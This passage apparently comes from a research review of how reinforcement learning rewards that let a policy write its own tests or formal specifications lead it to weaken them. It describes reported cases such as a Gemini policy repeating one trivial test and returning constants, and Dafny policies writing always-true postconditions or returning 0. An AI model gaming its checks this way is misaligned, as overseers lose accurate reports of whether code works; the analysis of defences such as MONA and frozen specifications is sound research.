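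Property-based tests are more often sound than example-based tests. Tanaka and colleagues discarded 48 of 468 example-based tests (10%) as faulty, but only 7 of 146 property-based tests (5%). In the sample from PBT-Bench, wrong assertions accounted for 59% of failures with example-based tests and 21% with properties. These results partly supply the comparison that He and colleagues' experiments lacked, and they support the view of He and colleagues that a model is less likely to state a false property than a false expected output. They are not evidence that properties reject more wrong programs.

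On large programs, the tests a model writes may not even be sound. In one experiment, Naziri and colleagues ran thousands of tests that Claude Opus 5 had written for compilers, databases and other systems. Two of the researchers classified 30 of the failures by hand and found only 9 genuine faults. A failure did not count as genuine if the test's own expectation was wrong. Maintainers have rejected only 3 of the team's 180 bug reports, partly because most of the reports came from separate runs in which a language model and then the researchers filtered the failures before reporting any. Maintainers have confirmed 109 reports, including 44 that duplicate other people's, and 68 are pending.

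Those reports also show that strong properties can detect wrong results. Only 24 of the 180 concern crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 concern wrong results, which a test can detect only if it specifies something about what the program should return. For one test, the agent wrote a 92-line model of a Unix scheduler, based on its manual, to predict when a job would run. The test showed that a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, would also run on a Monday.

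Even so, the agent's tests missed many crashes. Naziri and colleagues compared the agent on two compilers with MetaMut, a specialised tool that searches for inputs that crash a compiler. MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. The agent's tests did not target crashes, but any test can detect one if its generator produces the right input.

### Checking that a passing test means something

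The usual way to fix a false alarm is to narrow the generator. Maaz and colleagues built an agent, reused by Naziri and colleagues, whose prompt recommends this. If a test fails on an input the program was never meant to handle, the agent should restrict the generator's range or discard such inputs. If it can't generate exactly the valid inputs, it should miss some of them rather than include invalid ones, and the prompt describes 90% as good enough. This makes sense for a tool that sends reports to busy maintainers, but each such repair can weaken the test.

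In one session on the machine-learning library PyTorch, the agent found and reported a failure in a function that rearranges data. The function fails when the call names no dimensions to rearrange. The final version of the agent's test no longer generates such calls, so it would pass even with this fault present. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these tools record every input they exclude.

Maaz and colleagues' prompt also has the agent examine tests that pass. The agent must verify that each test calls the function with diverse inputs, actually checks the claimed property, and exercises the implementation that users call rather than a wrapper or a trivial function without the real logic. Done well, the check for diverse inputs would expose a factorisation test that draws only primes. But the agent makes these checks by reading and reflecting, and the prompt doesn't tell it to run the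 test on a deliberately broken program.

One of the bug reports that Maaz and colleagues print contains the kind of mistake that reflection can miss. The report is about a date library whose Easter function sometimes returns a day that is not a Sunday. The test asserts that the date falls on a Sunday in March or April, but the assertions are inside a block that catches and ignores every exception. Because a failed assertion in Python is an exception, the test as printed passes for every year, including 2480, which the report lists as its failing input. Running the test once against a function that always returned a Monday would have exposed the mistake. The agent that wrote the test was looking for bugs and got no reward for a pass.

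## What the reward teaches a policy that writes both code and checks

The broken Easter test was an oversight. When a policy is rewarded for passing its own checks, weak checks can also spread through training because programs pass them more often, even if no attempt is intended to cheat. Co-adaptation is this kind of reward-driven drift, in which code and checks come to suit each other rather than the task.

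In a single attempt, a shared error, such as the same misreading in both program and property, can look the same as co-adaptation, but it arises without any reward. They differ over a training run, because shared errors are present from the first step and co-adaptation grows as training proceeds.

### A worked example of the drift

This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentive works. For each task, the policy writes one program and one check, and it earns a single score for both, 1 if the program passes the check and 0 if it fails. The program is correct 40% of the time. With probability q, the check is strong and accepts only correct programs. Otherwise, it is vacuous and accepts every program.

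| | Strong check | Vacuous check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong program | 0 | 1 |

If the choice of check doesn't depend on whether the program is correct, the expected reward is:

0.4q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.6q

A policy that always writes strong checks averages 0.4, and one that never does averages 1. Training therefore lowers q.

An attempt scores 0 only when a wrong program meets a strong check. The score doesn't separate the effects of the program and the check, so the update makes both less likely. Suppose that in ten attempts with q at 0.5, two of the five programs with strong checks pass, as do all five with vacuous checks. The average score is 0.7, so each pass is 0.3 above average and each failure is 0.7 below. These differences sum to −1.5 for the attempts with strong checks and +1.5 for those with vacuous checks. If two of the programs with vacuous checks are also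 correct, the differences sum to +1.2 for attempts with correct programs and −1.2 for those with wrong ones. At this stage the policy is learning both to solve the task and to write weaker checks.

Which of these two lessons is stronger depends on how good the policy already is. If s is the share of programs that are correct, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − s). A small rise in s increases the reward by q times that rise, and a small fall in q increases it by (1 − s) times that fall. A policy that nearly always writes correct programs therefore gains little by weakening its checks. Once its checks are weak, it also gains little by writing better programs. The incentive to weaken checks is greatest on hard tasks, where a good check would be most useful.

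Once q reaches 0, every program passes, right or wrong, so a group-relative method such as GRPO gives the code no learning signal. Much of the signal disappears before then. The chance that all eight programs in a group pass is (1 − 0.6q)⁸, which is 6% when q is 0.5, 61% when q is 0.1 and 95% when q is 0.01.

The usual ways of learning more from such groups could make matters worse. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, sample four programs per problem and, if the scores are all equal, draw more, up to eight, until the scores differ. This was sensible because their tests came with the problems. With self-written checks, a group full of passes would keep growing until a strong check rejected a wrong program, and the update would then count against the check as well as the program. GRPO also commonly divides each score's distance from the group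 average by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight fails, this turns its deficit of 0.875 into about 2.65, so the update would count heavily against the few remaining strong checks that catch something.

A bonus for sound checks doesn't reduce the incentive to lower q. Both checks in the example are sound, so a bonus b raises the expected reward to 1 − 0.6q + b, and lowering q increases it by as much as before. Such a bonus can discourage false properties, but a vacuous property receives the same bonus as a strong one.

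A bonus for rejecting known wrong programs does change the incentive. Suppose the designer has a collection of them, some with subtler faults than the policy's own mistakes. The strong check catches 90% of this collection and the vacuous check catches none. If the bonus is w times the share caught, the expected reward becomes:

1 − 0.6q + 0.9wq

This rises with q once 0.9w exceeds 0.6, so w must be greater than two-thirds. The threshold is higher on harder tasks, since in general 0.9w must exceed 1 − s. For tasks that the policy solves only 5% of the time, w must be above 1.06. A single weight chosen to suit the average task could leave the drift in place on the hardest ones.

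The example also leaves out that a policy could write vacuous checks only when it predicts that its program is probably wrong. If its predictions were always right, it would earn the full reward of 1 while still writing strong checks on the 40% of tasks it solves. An audit that reported only the average strength of its checks would not show that the weak ones always accompany wrong programs.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the example, a policy that always writes strong checks and solves 40% of tasks has measured and true rewards of 0.4. One that writes only vacuous checks and solves nothing has a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the two reward functions are hackable.

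Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can choose their actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. By this standard, almost any imperfect reward is hackable, whether it comes from examples or from properties, so the definition can't be used to tell which kind of check is safer. It requires only that a bad change of policy exists, and they acknowledge that such a strict standard weakens the practical conclusion. Whether training would make that change depends on how learning proceeds.

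### What slows the drift

A policy can learn to prefer vacuous checks only if it sometimes writes them. If q is 0.999, a group of eight attempts contains a vacuous check less than 1% of the time. For a two-way choice, the expected update is proportional to 0.6q(1 − q), which is 250 times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.5. A policy that rarely writes vacuous checks at the start could therefore train for a long time with no visible change and then shift quickly. In the meantime it may get better at the tasks, which reduces the incentive to weaken its checks.

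Skalse and colleagues cite earlier reward-hacking experiments with a similarly abrupt pattern. The measured and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the measured one kept rising. Those experiments didn't involve self-written checks, but they are a reason not to treat early improvement in the true reward as evidence that it will last.

A designer can also penalise the policy for leaving the starting model. The usual penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. Counting only the choice of check, the penalised reward in the example is highest when:

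q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(−0.6/β)

Here q₀ is the starting value of q. If the policy starts with 90% strong checks, it settles at 83% when β is 1, at 31% when β is 0.2 and at 2% when β is 0.1. The penalty limits the drift but doesn't remove the incentive behind it. A high β also holds back useful changes, because the divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether it has become better or worse.

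Batjargal and Tomuro found that a KL penalty did little to keep a small model close to its starting point when it learned several roles at once. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 311 short Python problems. One run used GRPO alone. The other also taught the model to compare its own programs and repair the ones that failed, using the same small set of trainable weights for every role. After five rounds, the combined run's KL divergence was about 34 times that of the GRPO-only run, even though its penalty coefficient was higher (0.03 against 0.02).

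Over six rounds, the combined run's pass rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. Its success rate on HumanEval, which it never trained on, fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. This drop may be noise, since it amounts to fewer than four of the 164 problems and each method was run only once. It also wasn't co-adaptation, because the policy couldn't weaken the tests. The more useful findings are that the penalty failed to prevent a large drift and that a rising training score didn't mean better programs on other problems.

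### An experiment with self-written tests

The best evidence on a policy that writes its own checks comes from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests were ordinary examples with expected outputs.

The problems came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). The researchers found many incorrect tests and ambiguous descriptions in it, so they had a larger Gemini model rewrite the problems and add new ones. They then generated 20 solutions to each problem and kept the problem only if one group of agreeing solutions was clearly the largest. This left 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each had 10 to 20 trusted tests, which were not part of the policy's reward.

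Each attempt had two steps:

1. The policy read the problem and wrote ten tests. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash graded them, giving a test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The reward was the average grade, with a small deduction for writing more or fewer than ten tests.
2. The policy read the problem and its own tests, and wrote a program. The reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

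The reward for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. It measured validity and correctness but not coverage, so ten copies of one correct test could earn full marks. In effect it was a bonus for sound checks, and that kind of bonus made no difference in the worked example.

Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with ten random seeds. The policy reached a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on the trusted tests. The paper shows both results as curves and gives no final figures for the gap.

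In sample outputs from early in training, the tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and the programs had obvious faults. One program returned the larger of two numbers when the problem called for the smaller.

After 300 to 400 steps the programs had improved, but the tests were already narrower than those of a second policy trained by a different method. One task was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. All ten of the first policy's test inputs were either a single word or an empty text, so a program that treated a whole sentence as one word could have passed. Both policies also got a few expected outputs wrong.

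By about step 500, the policy was plainly gaming its own tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with [1,2,3,4,5] as both the input and the expected output, and a program that returned the input unchanged. Later, it typically repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that returned a constant.

The sorting case shows why weak tests lead to worse programs as well as failing to detect them. A program that sorts the list would also have passed all ten tests. Returning the list unchanged is eight characters shorter, which adds 0.016 to the reward under the length penalty. That is tiny compared with the reward for passing, but it was enough to favour the wrong program once the tests accepted both. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty made the behaviour particularly strong. The share of correct programs stays at 40% in the worked example as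 the checks weaken, but in real training it can fall, because anything else that raises the reward has more influence when the tests no longer separate good programs from bad ones.

The main reservation about the experiment is that the policy was told in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini had already been trained extensively on similar problems, so it would have had little left to learn without this instruction. But the instruction makes wrong programs more common, which increases the gain from easy tests. It probably also makes the policy more likely to happen to pair an easy test with a wrong program. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction affects exploration and learning in subtle ways. They say that ordinary reinforcement learning also leads to gaming without it, but they report no figures for that case.

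The researchers also built the task to study this failure, and they deliberately left coverage out of the reward. The experiment is good evidence that reward can teach a policy to write easy tests, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What the easy tests imply for properties

The tests at the end of this process were correct. For example, sorting [1,2,3,4,5] does give [1,2,3,4,5]. The tests' grade had so little weight that a policy could have written ten false tests and still gained reward overall if its pass rate rose by more than ten percentage points. But false tests were unnecessary, because an easy correct test earned both rewards. Properties prevent a policy from stating a false expected output, but they would not be enough to stop this kind of gaming, which works with correct tests.

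A policy could easily use the same trick with properties. For sorting, it could require that the output be ordered and contain the same elements as the input, but write a generator that produces only ordered lists. It could also generate random lists but drop the requirement that the output be ordered. Both checks are sound, and a program that returns its input unchanged always passes them. A judge that graded only the correctness of the checks would have no reason to mark either one down.

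Properties might still make gaming harder to learn. If the training system supplied random lists, repeating one convenient input would no longer work, so the policy would have to learn to leave out a rule. The experiment doesn't show how easily that would happen. A judge might also notice a missing rule more easily than a gap in ten examples, at least for a task as simple as sorting.

Hiding the program from the test writer is another possible defence. In a variant of *Code-A1* in which one model plays both roles, the model sees only the problem description when it writes tests, to discourage trivial tests that game the reward. This stops it from copying a faulty program's output into a test. But in the DeepMind experiment the policy wrote its tests before any program existed, and it still learned to write easy ones. Almost any program passes a trivial test, so the policy can write one without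 seeing the code. *Code-A1* acknowledges that hiding the program also limits how well the tests expose a particular program's flaws, because every program for a problem faces the same generic tests.

### Optimising each step separately

The second policy in the DeepMind experiment used the remedy that gives the paper its name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It changes which rewards count towards which step. Let T be the grade for the tests and P the reward for the program. The two methods train the test-writing step to maximise different totals:

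- Ordinary reinforcement learning: 0.1T + P
- MONA: 0.1T

The program-writing step maximises P under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an easy test raises P later, so the update reinforces writing easy tests. With MONA, the training system splits each attempt into two one-step episodes before the update, so the tests get no credit for the program's success.

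"Myopic" refers to this short horizon. A short horizon alone could produce a policy that neglects anything useful only later. An overseer therefore adds an approval score based on a prediction of how helpful a step will be, not on what actually happens next. In the coding task, the grade for valid and correct tests served as an imperfect approval score. Both policies had the same rewards available, so comparing them isolates the effect of passing the program's reward back to the tests.

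The policy trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the trusted tests. For the capitalisation problem, its tests included whole sentences, single letters and a text consisting of one space. For the sorting problem, its program simply sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both policies tried the gaming strategy during training, so the one trained with MONA hadn't just failed to find it. When it tried an easy test followed by a bad program, the test-writing step got no extra reward.

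The paper supports this by analyzing incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to whatever it affects. A policy has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that decision. The tests are part of the prompt for the second step, and that prompt affects P. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, P counts for the first decision, so the policy has an incentive to write tests that make the second step easy. MONA removes this incentive because P doesn't count for the first decision. More generally, the paper proves that a step trained with MONA has incentives to control its current situation and current rewards, but not later ones.

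A policy could still game the current reward by learning to write tests that look correct to the judge but aren't. It could also drift towards easy tests without fooling the judge, because simple expected outputs are easier to get right and a grade for correctness would favour them. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such cases, where a policy accidentally sets up a later hack because the setup also scores well in the short run.

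In the worked example, separate optimisation removes the 0.6 that a vacuous check gains. If vacuous and strong checks get the same grade, training no longer pushes q in either direction, but the policy still learns to write programs from whatever strong checks remain. This keeps the checks from getting weaker but doesn't strengthen them, whereas the bonus for rejecting wrong programs can. A policy that starts with mostly vacuous checks would still write mostly vacuous checks after training with MONA and a grade for correctness alone.

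Separate optimisation can also reduce performance. Some tests may help the policy to write a better program, for instance by clarifying an unusual case, but the reward for the tests doesn't include that later success. In theory nothing is lost if the approval score perfectly predicts the future value of each step, but real overseers can't predict that well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which made a move in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder. A policy trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because its overseer wouldn't approve it in advance. They advise against using MONA for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. They expect the method to become worthwhile when people can no longer reliably recognise gaming.

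The approval must also be independent of results, because gaming returned in another of the paper's tasks when the approval came from the outcome a frozen model reached.

MONA does not address gaming within a single step. In the second step the policy can see its tests and their expected outputs, so it could still write code that special-cases them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Checking properties on inputs from a trusted generator would help prevent this, so it complements separate optimisation, which reduces the incentive to write an easy check.

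A policy that writes its program, properties and generator in one response, and gets one score for all of them, has no separate steps to optimise. To optimise them separately, a designer would first have to split the response and find a reward for the properties that doesn't depend on whether the program passes.

### The search for a direct experiment

A limited search found no published training run that directly rewards a policy for passing randomised property-based tests it wrote itself. Each existing run lacks an important part of this setup.

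*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) uses property-based tests as part of the reward for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model learns to write programs with software libraries released after its original training, so there are few examples to learn from and no human-written tests. The training system creates the properties from type annotations in each library's source code, which record the kinds of values a function takes and returns. The policy can't weaken these properties, so the run can't show co-adaptation. Properties based on types alone are also likely to be weak, since a wrong number has the same type as the right one.

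In *HarnessLLM* (2025), the policy writes both the code that generates inputs and the code that checks outputs, which is close to writing a property-based test, but the programs under test come from elsewhere. The policy earns the full reward only if its check accepts a correct program and rejects a buggy one. If the check fails to do this but the inputs make the two programs behave differently, the policy earns 0.1. A vacuous check never earns the full reward, because it accepts the buggy program. This setup offers a way to train a policy to write properties, but it doesn't include the incentive to write a weak check that arises when the policy's own program must pass it.

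*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* trains one policy to write both code and checks, but the checks are example-based and the reward depends on trusted tests. A policy that writes formal specifications for its own code is closer in one respect to a policy that writes its own property-based checks, because it can make a proof easier by specifying less.

A direct experiment could train the same model under three conditions. The model would write its own examples in the first, its own properties and input generator in the second, and only its own properties in the third, where the training system would supply the inputs. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure how often the model's programs pass its own checks, how often they pass trusted tests, and what share of known wrong programs its checks reject. If properties resist gaming better than examples,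 the gap between the two pass rates should grow more slowly in the second and third conditions than in the first. A fall in the share of wrong programs rejected would mean that the checks had weakened during training, which would help to distinguish co-adaptation from shared error.

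## Training against formal specifications that hold for every input

A randomised test can pass a wrong program because its properties are too weak or because its inputs miss the fault. Formal verification doesn't depend on test inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification on every valid input, so if a wrong program passes, the problem must be in the specification. Training runs that use verifiers therefore show how a policy games its reward when it can't rely on gaps in the test inputs.

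### Preconditions, postconditions and proofs

Most of these training runs use Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification for factorisation could look like this:

```
method Factorize(n: int) returns (f: seq<int>)
  requires n >= 2
  ensures Product(f) == n
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |f| ==> f[i] <= f[j]
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |f| ==> IsPrime(f[i])
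```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the input must meet. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which the output must meet whenever the precondition holds. They restate the three factorisation rules: the list must have the right product, be in order and contain only primes. The programmer defines Product and IsPrime elsewhere in the file, and |f| is the length of the list.

Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. Because the number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, the programmer also supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. For a program that factorises n, the invariant could be that the product of the factors found so far and the number still to be factorised equals n.

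A verifier that checks the specification for every input would always reject a factorization program that tests d² < N instead of d² ≤ N, a bug that 100 random inputs usually miss. But a policy that is allowed to edit the specification can restrict the inputs with a precondition, just as it could with a narrow test generator. If it adds "requires IsPrime(n)", a program that returns [n] is provably correct.

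A verifier can also reject a correct program if the proof is incomplete, so a reward based on it is not sound.

Property-based tests have the same loopholes as a formal specification of the same conditions, because a program that provably meets a condition on every valid input will also pass any randomised test of that condition on valid inputs. How often a policy finds the loopholes may differ between proofs and tests, because a weaker specification makes both the program and its proof easier to write.

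### Weak specifications that come with the task

A policy can exploit a weak specification without being able to edit it. In the May 2026 MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on Dafny versions of 618 programming problems. Each task supplied a description, a specification and an empty method. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It was also 0 if the program changed the specification or included an instruction to skip the proof.

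The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at the best checkpoint. Tan reports these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they aren't exactly the share of programs verified, because the reward also includes credit for compiling. At the best checkpoint, that share must have been between 53.4% and 58.1%.

Tan then looked at five held-out tasks whose outputs the system had logged throughout the run. The programs had become very short and had almost stopped changing between checkpoints. One task, about packing cowbells, had a single postcondition, "result >= 0". The policy's program only set the result to 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it because 0 satisfies that postcondition.

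Tan calls this behaviour specification hacking and lists three patterns. The last column of the table adds what each pattern means for someone who wants to use the program.

| Weakness in the task or reward | What the policy learned to do | Is the program wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition demands too little | Return a constant | Usually |
| The specification contains a function that computes the answer | Call that function | No, if the function is right |
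| Compiling earns 0.1 | Write standard code that compiles but doesn't verify | Unproved, and possibly wrong |

Only the cowbell pattern shows a true property accepting a wrong program. In the farm-area task, by contrast, the postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), which the file defined as ab − a − b + 1, and the policy called that function and returned its value. The answer is correct, although this defeats the exercise's purpose of teaching the model to write algorithms. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from each pattern, or how much was real progress.

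To address this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider benchmark on how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of them, but only 196 of the 677 tasks (29%) from the source used in the first run. This suggests that many specifications in the dataset were weak or gave away too much of the solution, even though no policy had a chance to weaken them. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the 71% it rejected is not a measured rate of bad specifications.

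On the filtered tasks, the same small model's average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Its reward on the training tasks fell too, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan attributes the difficulty to a more accurate but sparser reward. If a program has a 0.3% chance of verifying, a group of eight contains a success only 2.4% of the time, so the policy learns little from most groups. The weak specifications had made the reward easier to exploit, but also easier to learn from.

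A later run did better on the filtered benchmark. Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, showed it the verifier's error messages, and allowed up to four attempts per task. The model's score rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, which is the better measure of what its training achieved. Tan describes the result as a rise from 9.7%, the small model's final score with one attempt, but acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of model size, extra attempts and a different reward. The model rarely succeeded by directly using the error messages to repair a failed attempt, since 87 of the 90 successful attempts in the validation logs verified at the first try.

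The cowbell result applies to randomised tests without adjustment. But the policy didn't write the specification, so the run only shows how a policy adapts its code to a weak specification. It doesn't show how reward leads a policy to weaken the specification itself.

### When the policy writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write formal specifications. The policy receives a Dafny program with its specification removed and must return the same program with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants added. The researchers took about 20,000 programs, mostly translated from Python, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reference specification for each. They first trained the models on 3,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs.

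The first reward function rewarded specifications that compiled and that Dafny could verify against the code. The policy learned to leave out clauses that the verifier couldn't confirm and to write clauses that are always true. For a program that sets up a game board, it wrote postconditions that included 500 <= 5000 and "abc" == "abc". For another program, it wrote a condition followed by "or true".

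A less obvious example is more worrying. One program searches an n-by-n grid for a cell marked "p" and returns its position. The reference specification required the returned cell to contain a "p". The policy's specification required only that both coordinates lie between −1 and n − 1. A program that returned (−1, −1) for every grid would meet that requirement, even though it looks like a sensible range check.

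Yan and colleagues then added a reward for strength. Let pre_R and post_R be the reference precondition and postcondition, and let pre_P and post_P be the policy's. The policy earns the extra reward if Dafny can prove two implications:

1. pre_R ⇒ pre_P
2. pre_R ⇒ (post_P ⇒ post_R)

The first test requires the policy's specification to cover every input that the reference covers. For factorisation, "requires IsPrime(n)" would fail, because n ≥ 2 doesn't imply that n is prime. The second test requires every output that the policy's specification accepts to satisfy the reference too. A specification without the product rule would fail, because it accepts [2,3] for 12. Adding trivial clauses doesn't help, since they imply nothing. But an impossible postcondition such as 0 == 1 implies everything and would pass, so the second test means little unless the code must also verify against the policy's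 specification.

The table shows results on 512 held-out programs. "Strong" means that the specification passed both implication tests.

| Model size | Verified before RL | Verified, first reward | Verified, strength reward added | Strong before RL | Strong, first reward | Strong, strength reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| 1.5B | 41.6% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 22.1% | 27.0% | 40.4% |
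| 3B | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

With the first reward, the smallest model verified 59 percentage points more of its specifications, but the share of strong specifications rose by less than 3 points, so the reward mostly turned failures into weak passes. Assuming every strong specification also verified, strong ones fell from 54% to 22% of those that passed for the smallest model, and from 54% to 40% for the largest. The 3B model's training curves also show the share of strong specifications declining during training on the first reward, although its reported value of 30.7% is still above its starting point.

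The strength reward reversed the pattern at every model size, but it also lowered the verification rate, since a policy that states more has more to prove. The improvement extended to 300 harder programs, each built by combining several functions. On those programs, the final version of the 14B model, which was trained with two further terms to keep its outputs varied, raised the share of strong specifications from 4.7% to 7.7%.

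"Strong" here means at least as strong as what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, so a weak specification can qualify if the reference is also weak. The implication test may also have a gap. Yan and colleagues print the specification that the policy wrote for the grid program after training with the strength reward, and present it as strictly stronger than the reference. It has two postconditions: if both returned coordinates are −1, the grid contains no "p", and if neither is −1, the returned cell contains a "p". Neither applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that returned (−1, 0) for every grid would satisfy the specification as printed.

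This is probably because the system inserts the implications into the given program before Dafny tries to prove them. Dafny can then use facts about what that program returns, and the program may never return (−1, 0). That is enough to describe one fixed program, but a specification meant to check other programs needs a test that doesn't depend on the code. *SpecRL*, a 2026 system, instead rewards specifications based on tests.

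*Re:Form* is the clearest evidence so far that rewarding a policy for passing its own checks favours weak checks. Its implications for property-based tests are limited because the policy couldn't change the program, so it could raise its reward only through the specification and the proof. A policy that writes both the program and its tests could also raise its reward by writing better code.

The need for a proof matters more. A true and useful postcondition can fail to verify because the policy didn't find the right loop invariant, so the policy can gain by dropping it even if the code is perfect. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rego and colleagues in which GPT-4o wrote specifications that preserved a program's behaviour but didn't verify. Reward for verification would push such a model to drop the unproved parts. A property-based test needs no proof, so a policy with a correct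 program loses nothing by stating a true property. *Re:Form* therefore probably overstates the drift that property-based tests would cause on tasks that the policy can solve. On tasks that it gets wrong, the policy would lose the reward by stating a strong property under either kind of check.

### When one model sets specifications for another

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, gave the specifications and the programs to separate roles. They used Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, and a solver with 3 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

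1. The solver tries every specification in the pool several times, and Verus checks its programs.
2. The researchers retrain the solver on programs that verified, with at most one for each specification.
3. The system labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded.
4. A proposer model sees some labelled examples and writes new specifications at a requested level of difficulty, which join the pool.

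The extra specifications helped considerably. With one attempt per problem, the solver trained with them verified 25.3% of a set of basic Python problems translated to Verus, while a solver retrained on the original pool alone verified 11.0%. On a translated version of HumanEval, the rates were 16.2% and 11.0%. When the initial pool was the benchmark's own specifications without solutions, the rate on the basic problems rose from 3.8% to 36.8%. These figures are averages over five runs.

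The proposer could in principle fill the pool with vacuous specifications such as "the result is not negative", but it had no incentive to, because it received no reward or parameter updates. Only the labelled examples in its prompt changed. A vacuous specification would also be labelled "easy", because the solver would nearly always meet it, so asking for a hard problem steers the proposer away from it.

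The other safeguards are weaker. The system removes duplicates and checks that the preconditions and postconditions are valid, but a trivial specification can be both new and valid. Difficulty is also an imperfect sign that a specification is meaningful. A pointless condition can be hard to prove, and the system labels a specification "impossible" both when no program can meet it and when it is merely too hard for the current solver. Rewarding the proposer for the solver's success would favour trivial specifications, while rewarding it for the solver's failure would favour contradictory ones.

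Trivial specifications also do less harm in this arrangement. Each one defines a new exercise, so a program that meets it has solved the exercise, and the worst result is wasted training. But when a policy writes properties for a task that somebody else has set, a trivial property rewards a program that doesn't do the task. Wilf and colleagues also measured success on specifications that the proposer hadn't written. Their results show that model-written specifications can be useful training material, but not that a policy can be trusted to judge its own answers with them.

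Wilf and colleagues retrained only on successes partly because Verus can reject correct programs. An update that also penalised failures, as GRPO does, could teach the solver to avoid correct code. A property-based test doesn't reject correct programs if its properties are true, its inputs are valid and the code that checks the properties is right.

### Freezing the specification

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model also writes the specification, "a verified program certifies whatever the model chose to state." They cite two other 2026 papers as evidence that models weaken specifications in practice. *VeriEquivBench*, by Zeng and colleagues, evaluates specifications by equivalence, and a study by Fan and colleagues examines specifications that models wrote for VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java. Ma and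 colleagues give no rates from either paper, so the citations support the claim that weakening happens but not any estimate of how often.

Their own response is to take the choice away from the policy. The task supplies the specification, and the policy must return it unchanged with the code and proof added. An audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original. Any clause that the policy weakens, strengthens, removes or adds counts as a failure, while changes to layout or comments don't. A second check looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The audit overrides the verifier, as the possible scores show:

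| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission during the whole session | −1.5 |
| A claim assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

Partial proofs earn credit according to the share of proof obligations they meet. The system counts the task's obligations before the policy writes anything, because otherwise the policy could add the loop invariant "true" and get credit for proving it. The same precaution would matter for any reward based on the share of properties passed. A factoriser that satisfies two of the three properties scores 67%, but if the policy added seven trivial properties, the same factoriser would satisfy nine out of ten and score 90%.

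Ma and colleagues also had to judge claims that the policy wrote itself. In their annotation repair task, the code is already correct, and the policy supplies only the loop invariants and other proof steps. The system holds back the steps of a reference proof and tests whether the policy's annotations are enough to establish them. An early version inserted each reference step as an additional loop invariant. Running programs deliberately annotated with only vacuous invariants showed that this test was too easy. They passed most of the time, because the verifier could assume the added invariant while proving it. When the system instead inserted each step as a separate assertion, their pass rate fell to roughly a third of its former level.

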